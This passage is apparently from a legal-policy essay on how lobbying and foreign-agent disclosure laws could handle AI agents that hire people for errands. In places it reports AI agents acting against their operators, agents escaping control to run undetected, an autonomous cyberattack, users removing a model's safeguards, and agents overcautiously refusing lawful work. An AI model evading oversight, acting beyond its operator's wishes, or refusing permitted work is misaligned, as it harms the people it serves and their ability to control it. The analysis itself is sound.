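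If the woman must identify her client when an official asks, the site would have to tell her the client's name before she accepts the job, not just store it. For other tasks, such as queuing for concert tickets, the site could keep the name confidential unless the worker had a claim or investigators obtained a court order.

Software can enforce a rule like this better than a clause in the terms of service can. Desai and Riedl argue that the client-server design of modern software, in which one program must request a service from another, can constrain an AI agent arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a site's server could reject every listing from an unverified account, however persuasive the AI agent's arguments were.

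Evasion is the main weakness. A hidden operator could pay someone to open the account, as North Korean remote workers did with American helpers. It could also recruit through social media or a site in another country. Hadfield and colleagues think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly. That is a good reason to confine the duty to sites that let software hire people, and perhaps to the riskier tasks on them. Even someone paid to open an account would be a real person investigators could question, unlike an invented account name.

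### AI agents that refuse to break the law

The law could require AI agents to refuse unlawful work, instead of finding someone to blame afterwards. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and require designers to build them to obey those duties. It contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for the person they serve.

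O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate laws into code one at a time, as earlier writers mostly imagined, because current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. They would require proof that an AI agent follows the law before anyone could deploy it in high-stakes settings, especially government. In other settings, fines and lawsuits might be enough.

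A law-following AI agent often would not refuse to send someone to lobby unregistered, because neither the $200 errand nor a series of them split among different people breaks the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Even hiring one person for enough errands that she had to register would be lawful. The AI agent could comply by telling her who the client is and warning her about the registration deadline.

The answer is different if a foreign ministry tells its AI agent to hire her under an invented American name, because a human who arranged that might be guilty of causing her failure to register under FARA. An AI agent that had to follow the same rules should refuse to conceal the ministry's role. It is unclear whether the proposal would require this. O'Keefe and colleagues are uncertain which laws should count, and they give central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law priority over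 "more niche areas". They would also let an AI agent take some legal risks. FARA carries criminal penalties, but few people would call it a central part of criminal law. A legislature that wanted AI agents to obey FARA would therefore be wise to name it explicitly.

An AI agent might also be too cautious. FARA is broad and its exemptions are complicated, so the agent might turn down lawful work for a Swiss watchmaker because the client was foreign. An agent that tried to follow the law could still help the ministry if its instructions falsely described the ministry as an American charity.

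Frontier AI companies already tell their AI agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, but a developer's instruction is not a legal duty. Two state laws have moved slightly towards the idea of such a duty. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to the risk of AI models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. That list does not include bribery or unregistered lobbying.

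### How each reform would handle the four cases

The table assumes that registration, A-corps and marketplace checks are compulsory. If they were voluntary, most entries for a hidden operator would become "no effect".

| Reform | Known operator | Hidden operator | AI agent departs from its operator's wishes | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution rule | Confirms that the operator is responsible | Makes the operator responsible but does not reveal it | Makes the operator responsible for an errand it did not want | Leads to the company, not to a human |
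| Registration of AI agents | Adds little | Reveals the operator if it registers honestly | Identifies the operator but does not decide whether it is responsible | Identifies a human only if the register requires one |
| A-corp | Makes the A-corp the client | Leads to a human owner, unless someone lends a name | Makes the A-corp the client if the AI agent used its credentials | Leads to a human owner with limited liability |
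| Marketplace checks | Add little | Identify the operator or its front | Identify the account holder | Identify the company and a human who controls it |
| Law-following AI | Stops only unlawful errands | May prevent unlawful concealment | Does not stop a lawful but unwanted errand | Stops only unlawful errands and identifies nobody |

Marketplace checks and the attribution rule complement each other because the checks provide a name and the rule prevents the person named from blaming the software.

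### Operators abroad, downloaded models and lost control

If the operator is abroad, an American court may be able to declare it responsible but have no way to make it pay. Money held in the United States would help, whether as a bond under Werbach's full registration or as funds in the marketplace's escrow account. Delaware's requirement that operators accept its courts' jurisdiction would also help, but only with operators that want to join the programme. Marketplace checks would still work if the site did business in the United States. Arbel and colleagues hope that control over access to American customers and computing power would discourage companies from moving to a country with weaker rules. A foreign ministry that needs an errand done in person in Washington cannot move it elsewhere, but it can recruit someone to do it through a foreign website.

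An operator that downloads an open-weight model escapes any rule that depends on the developer's supervision. This matters most for law-following AI, because users can undo a developer's training. Arbel and colleagues cite a case in which volunteers removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released for download. Attribution and marketplace checks would still apply, because they don't depend on which model the AI agent uses.

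The hardest case is an AI agent that nobody controls. Hadfield and colleagues describe a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators eventually traced it to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that AI systems with no human behind them might run on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including that one, and Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether the company's safeguards were adequate. A successful claim would suggest that a developer can still be answerable for an AI agent that has escaped its control, but a lawsuit about cyberattacks would not settle who counts as a lobbyist's client.

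An attribution statute could handle some of these cases by defining the operator as the last person who knowingly deployed the AI agent. That would cover an association that forgot to switch its agent off. It would be less fair to someone whose agent was stolen, so the statute would need an exception for operators who took reasonable precautions and reported the loss.

Compulsory checks could not identify a human responsible for an uncontrolled AI agent if there was none, but without valid credentials the agent could not post a listing on a compliant site or easily rent more computing power. Its best way around the checks would be cryptocurrency, which it can hold and send without proving who it is. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train AI agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency without a human's explicit instruction. An agent that lacked this training and had some cryptocurrency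 could still write to the woman directly and offer her $200, and none of these reforms would let her find out who was asking.

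## Could people be required to disclose that an AI system directs them?

Congress could probably require paid lobbyists to disclose that an AI system directs them, but no legislature appears to have considered such a requirement. The duty would fall on the person taking direction, unlike rules for operators or marketplaces. It would be hard to draft a duty that covers people who take direction from an AI system but not the far larger number who only ask a chatbot for advice. A duty that covered both would be too broad, a fault critics already find in FARA, and it might violate the First Amendment.

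### Few proposals so far

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, called for a public debate about where to draw "the boundary of artificial influence" on policy. Nay worried that people would check AI-written messages to officials less and less, and that policy would drift away from what citizens want even if no AI system was seeking power. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nay agreed that a full solution would need new legislation, but knew of none under consideration. There still seems to be no bill that would require lobbyists or foreign agents to disclose that an AI system directs them.

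Several recent proposals come close to such a requirement, but they mostly concern who or what wrote a text. *Did AI write that speech?* (Fanning, 2026) describes a New York bill that would make lawmakers say whether AI wrote a speech. Another bill, listed by the New York State Senate, would require disclosure of generative AI in civil lawsuits. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) describes a California bill that would require state agencies to disclose generative AI in any communication with the public. WJCT News (2026) reports that a California lawmaker wants to stop the use of AI to write the state's laws. None of these proposals would affect the woman who argues for a bill in Washington for $200, because she is not a lawmaker, a litigant or an agency.

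In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed applying an existing law on aiding and abetting to the developers and deployers of autonomous systems, according to Forkast (2026). Prosecutors might use that law to punish an operator after a crime, but it would not require someone meeting a legislator's aide to disclose beforehand that an AI system directs them.

### Name the software, or add a statement?

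Congress could add AI systems to the LDA's definition of a client and to FARA's definition of a foreign principal. The registers would then list the software as the party behind the lobbyist, which would probably make them less useful. If the trade association's AI agent ran on a model with a million other customers, the model's name would not show who wanted the bill, and the association could claim that the entry was all the disclosure the law required. An AI system also cannot answer an auditor's letter or pay a fine.

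A required statement would avoid this problem because the lobbyist would still name the association as her client, and would add that an AI system chose or worded her instructions. Someone who does a single errand files no form, so she would have to make the statement during the meeting. The LDA already requires her to identify her client if an official asks. She should make the new statement without being asked, because the aide has no reason to suspect that software is involved.

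The statement would add little if the woman could already name the association and the association did want the meeting. It would matter more if the AI agent had departed from its operator's wishes or ran a company, because the aide would learn that perhaps no human holds the view she is hearing. The aide would also learn that the visit may have taken almost no effort to organise, which makes it weaker evidence that anyone cares about the bill.

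### Where advice ends and direction begins

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King distinguish chatbots, which wait for the next prompt, from AI agents. This distinction doesn't determine whether a person is acting under an AI system's direction, because someone can promise to obey a chatbot or be free to ignore an AI agent's advice.

If direction meant that the AI system sets the goal, the test would leave out most paid errands, because an association usually sets the goal and leaves the AI agent to choose the steps. It can also be hard to say where a goal came from. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on agency law, describes an AI agent's behaviour as the joint product of its training, the provider's policies and instructions that the user never sees. The worker may not know the goal, and so could not report it. In one of Krook's examples, an AI agent organising a terrorist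 attack has people run legal errands, such as buying fertiliser and renting storage space, without telling them the goal.

How much a person loses by refusing is more informative than whether they are free to refuse, because nearly everyone is. The woman could have ignored the listing, and an employee can resign. But someone who ignores the AI agent's script loses $200, while someone who ignores a chatbot's talking points loses nothing.

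Payment that depends on compliance is therefore a better marker. It is also the easiest to prove, because the listing includes the price and the marketplace holds the money until the AI agent has checked the work. But it does not cover volunteers, and an operator could avoid it by paying in advance. It also works poorly for salaried staff, because an employee will not lose a month's pay for ignoring one message, though she may lose her job if she ignores all of them.

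Basing the duty to disclose on an advance promise to obey would cover volunteers, and such a promise resembles the consent that agency law requires. However, people rarely make one explicitly, and a marketplace could take all its workers outside the duty by stating in its terms that each one "exercises independent judgment". A court would have to look at how the parties behaved as well as what they signed.

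Whether an act is regulated, as lobbying is, doesn't distinguish direction from advice. A delivery driver follows an app's directions all day, and nobody needs a public statement about it. But limiting the duty to certain acts reduces the harm when the other markers give the wrong answer. If the duty applies only to lobbying and election campaigning, a mistake means that a few people have to make a one-sentence disclosure that wasn't needed.

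### A sample definition

The most workable definition would probably require a regulated act and either payment or a promise. The wording below is an illustration, not a proposal from any legislature.

> A person acts under the direction of an AI system if, when contacting a public official about legislation or policy, or campaigning in an election, (a) she follows specific instructions that an AI system chose or worded; (b) no human with authority over the work reviewed them before she received them; (c) she follows them for payment, or because she agreed in advance to do so; and (d) she knows, or has good reason to believe, that they came from an AI system. She must state at the start of the contact that an AI system directs her work, and either name the system's operator or state that she does not know who the operator is.

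| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An association's employee asks a chatbot for talking points before she meets a legislator's aide | No | Neither her pay nor a promise obliges her to use them |
| An unpaid man visits a legislator's office because his chatbot suggested it | No | He receives nothing and promised nothing |
| A self-employed lobbyist receives a daily list of calls to make from her client's AI agent | Depends | She is covered only if she has to follow the list and nobody at the client reviewed it |
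| An employee lobbies as an AI agent instructs, after her manager clicked "approve all" | Probably | Clicking a button is not a review, but this may be hard to prove |
| A volunteer knocks on the doors that a campaign's chatbot selects, as she promised to do | Yes, unless the campaign reviewed the list | Her promise takes the place of payment |
| A woman reads an AI agent's script to a legislator's aide for $200 | Yes, if nobody reviewed the script and she has reason to believe that an AI system wrote it | She must follow the script to get her fee |

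As the manager's case shows, the main loophole is that an operator could keep all its workers outside the definition by paying one person to skim the scripts. That may be acceptable if the person actually reads them, since a human has then taken responsibility for the words. The AI agent's logs would help to show whether this happened, since three hundred approvals in one minute would indicate that the person had not reviewed the scripts. Removing condition (b) would close the loophole, but the duty would then cover a lot of ordinary office work in which a manager uses AI to draft instructions and checks them before sending.

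The worker on the $200 errand may not meet condition (d), because marketplace workers often cannot tell whether software has hired them. Without that condition, the law would penalise people for failing to disclose something they had no way of knowing. The duty would work much better alongside a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves to the workers they hire.

A yes-or-no disclosure rule can be hard to apply, as the example of the lobbyist with the call list shows. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) uses interviews and surveys of freelancers and clients to examine a related problem, whether freelancers should disclose their own use of AI. It found that freelancers' habits, clients' expectations and formal policies did not match. The study recommends proportionate rules built around realistic scenarios, so official guidance on a disclosure duty should probably include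 worked examples like the six above.

### What the First Amendment allows

The duty would apply to human speakers, who have full First Amendment rights, so it would not matter whether the AI system has any.

Lobbying registers are fairly secure against constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal registration law narrowly and upheld it, because Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which let corporations spend freely on election advertising, eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that made sponsors of such advertising identify themselves. They applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest.

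*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the test harder to pass by requiring that a disclosure rule also be narrowly tailored to its purpose, although it need not be the least restrictive option available. California had required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors, in confidence, to help detect fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three because California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them in its investigations.

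Courts would probably uphold a rule that added a line about AI direction to a lobbyist's registration. In 2009, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the LDA's disclosure rule for outside organisations that fund and help to direct lobbying, and found that it would pass even the strictest test. But the government might struggle to show why AI direction matters. Legislators need a client's name to know whose interests are involved, while disclosing an AI system's role would mostly show them how somebody prepared the message. Lobbyists don't have to disclose that an intern wrote their script. The government's best answer is that an AI agent may be promoting a view that nobody holds, or making one operator look like many people. Since there is no documented case of an AI agent hiring a lobbyist on its own initiative, a court might still decide, as in *Bonta*, that the government does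 not need the information.

Requiring a spoken disclosure also raises a compelled-speech problem. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised in the past year went to charity. But the Court said states could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. "An AI system directs my work" is about as short and factual as "I am a professional fundraiser", so requiring it would be much easier to defend than requiring a paragraph of warnings about AI.

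Requiring disclosure in election campaigning is legally riskier still. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not ban anonymous leaflets like hers. It distinguished lobbyists, whose direct access to officials can create an appearance of corruption if it stays secret. In 1999 the Court also struck down a Colorado law that made people collecting signatures for ballot initiatives wear name badges.

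A volunteer who canvasses door to door is more like McIntyre than like a lobbyist. The operator might be too, if the operator is a private citizen whose AI agent pays a neighbour to deliver unsigned leaflets. The election half of the sample definition is therefore the most likely to fail in court, and a cautious legislature would limit it to paid workers on large campaigns.

FARA already requires labels on material that registered agents distribute for foreign principals. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, but feared for his reputation because the act classed them as "political propaganda". In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's use of the term, partly because Keene could still show the films and explain them to his audience. A neutral statement that an AI system directs someone ought to be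 easier to defend than "political propaganda", a term Congress removed from the act in 1995.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which campaigns for the freedom of civil-society groups, thinks the case offers FARA little protection today. Its *Comments on Civil Liberties Concerns Created by Proposed Amendments to FARA's Regulations* (2025) call the ruling narrow because the Court did not decide whether the act's overall scope was constitutional. ICNL also argues that FARA regulates speech by its content, since it covers political activities but exempts academic and religious ones, so courts should apply the strictest test. Drafters of an AI disclosure duty would face a dilemma, because limiting the duty to politics would make it narrower but also tie it more closely to the content of speech.

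Courts have had few chances to settle such arguments. Barry (2026) writes in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act: Its Structural Failures and the Case for Reform* that the fullest First Amendment analysis of FARA is still in a 1972 trial court ruling.

### Why critics think FARA is already too broad

The best-known example of political use of FARA is the 1951 prosecution of W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil-rights leader. He had circulated a petition against nuclear weapons that prosecutors linked to a French organisation. The judge acquitted him, but his reputation never recovered in his lifetime, as ICNL's Nick Robinson told a House hearing (Robinson, 2022).

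More recent cases also show how broadly the act can apply. ICNL describes a Pennsylvania church that printed signs for European visitors coming to an anti-abortion march in Washington. The Justice Department told the church to register as the visitors' publicity agent because it had acted at their "request". In a 2024 opinion, the department treated someone as an agent for acting in "coordination" with a foreign principal, although the act does not use that word.

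Registration also carries risks. The public filings can include employees' home addresses, and ICNL reports that donors have turned away from groups that registered. Groups may also avoid lawful work for fear of prosecution. *“Foreign Agents” in an Interconnected World* (Robinson 2020) adds that other governments have cited FARA to justify laws they then used against dissenters. Georgia's parliament passed a close copy of FARA in April 2025, over the objections of groups that feared the government would use it against them.

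These criticisms would apply with more force if Congress simply added AI systems to FARA's list of foreign principals. Someone who put up a poster because a chatbot suggested it might then be acting at an AI system's "request", and FARA has no minimum amount of money or activity that would exempt her. The Justice Department could not pursue everyone in her position, so it would have to choose whom to pursue, and critics of the government would have good reason to worry that it would choose them.

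Barry would bring FARA closer to ordinary agency law. The essay recommends that Congress

- use the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires control and consent
- limit foreign principals to governments, political parties and those acting for them
- limit political activities to attempts to change government policy, leaving out attempts to sway public opinion
- exempt minor activities.

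Under these changes, neither the church nor someone who lobbied for a privately owned Swiss watchmaker would have to register. The unpaid man would not have to register either, even if a foreign ministry ran his chatbot, because he never agreed to act under its control. The drawback of a narrower law is that a ministry could use friendly suggestions to send people to Congress without anyone having to register. The worker the ministry paid $200 would still be its agent, because she accepted the job and the ministry controlled it through its software. But she would not have to register if Congress set the exemption for minor activities above $200.

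Barry also proposes that Congress pass a separate law on foreign digital misinformation. FARA requires proof of a relationship between an agent and a foreign principal, but online campaigns often involve anonymous operators abroad, automated accounts and Americans who spread the content without knowing its source. The essay does not draft the new law, but one that covered only online content would not apply to a worker who delivers an AI agent's message in person.

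Barry doubts that Congress will narrow FARA. A bill before the Senate would instead expand the law's definition of a foreign principal to include some non-profits that receive anything of value from certain countries. Barry thinks court challenges are a more realistic route to reform.

### The case for a narrow duty

Disclosure has benefits that even its critics accept. A speaker introducing the Quincy Institute's *A New Era of Foreign Lobbying Transparency* (2024) reported that about 2,300 foreign agents were working in the United States for 730 foreign principals from 150 countries, figures available only because of FARA. The first figure presumably includes individual employees of registered firms. Robinson (2022), in *Fixing the FARA Mess*, acknowledges that the act has provided needed transparency about lobbying by foreign governments.

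Robinson argued in 2020 that foreign-agent laws are most defensible when someone is clearly acting at the direction or control of a foreign government or party, and when the activity is central to democracy, such as lobbying or electioneering. Both conditions suggest limits for an AI disclosure duty, even though the directing party would often be American. The duty should require clear direction, not just a chatbot's suggestion, and should apply only to lobbying and, more cautiously, to elections.

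A disclosure rule could also avoid most of FARA's burdens. A worker would tell the official she meets, in one sentence, that an AI system directs her. She wouldn't have to file her home address or call herself anyone's agent. A modest civil fine for knowingly omitting the disclosure would probably be enough. Prison would be out of proportion for a task that takes an afternoon, and a criminal penalty would give officials more power to threaten people they dislike.

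Even a narrow duty to disclose could hurt small groups. Nay suggested that AI might make lobbying more affordable for non-profits and individual citizens, who cannot pay a Washington firm. If aides took AI-directed visitors less seriously, these groups would suffer most, because a wealthy client could pay people to write its scripts. The exception for human review would help, since a charity could avoid the statement by having someone read the script before the worker received it. Unlike the LDA's time test, the exception would also encourage people to check an AI agent's work.
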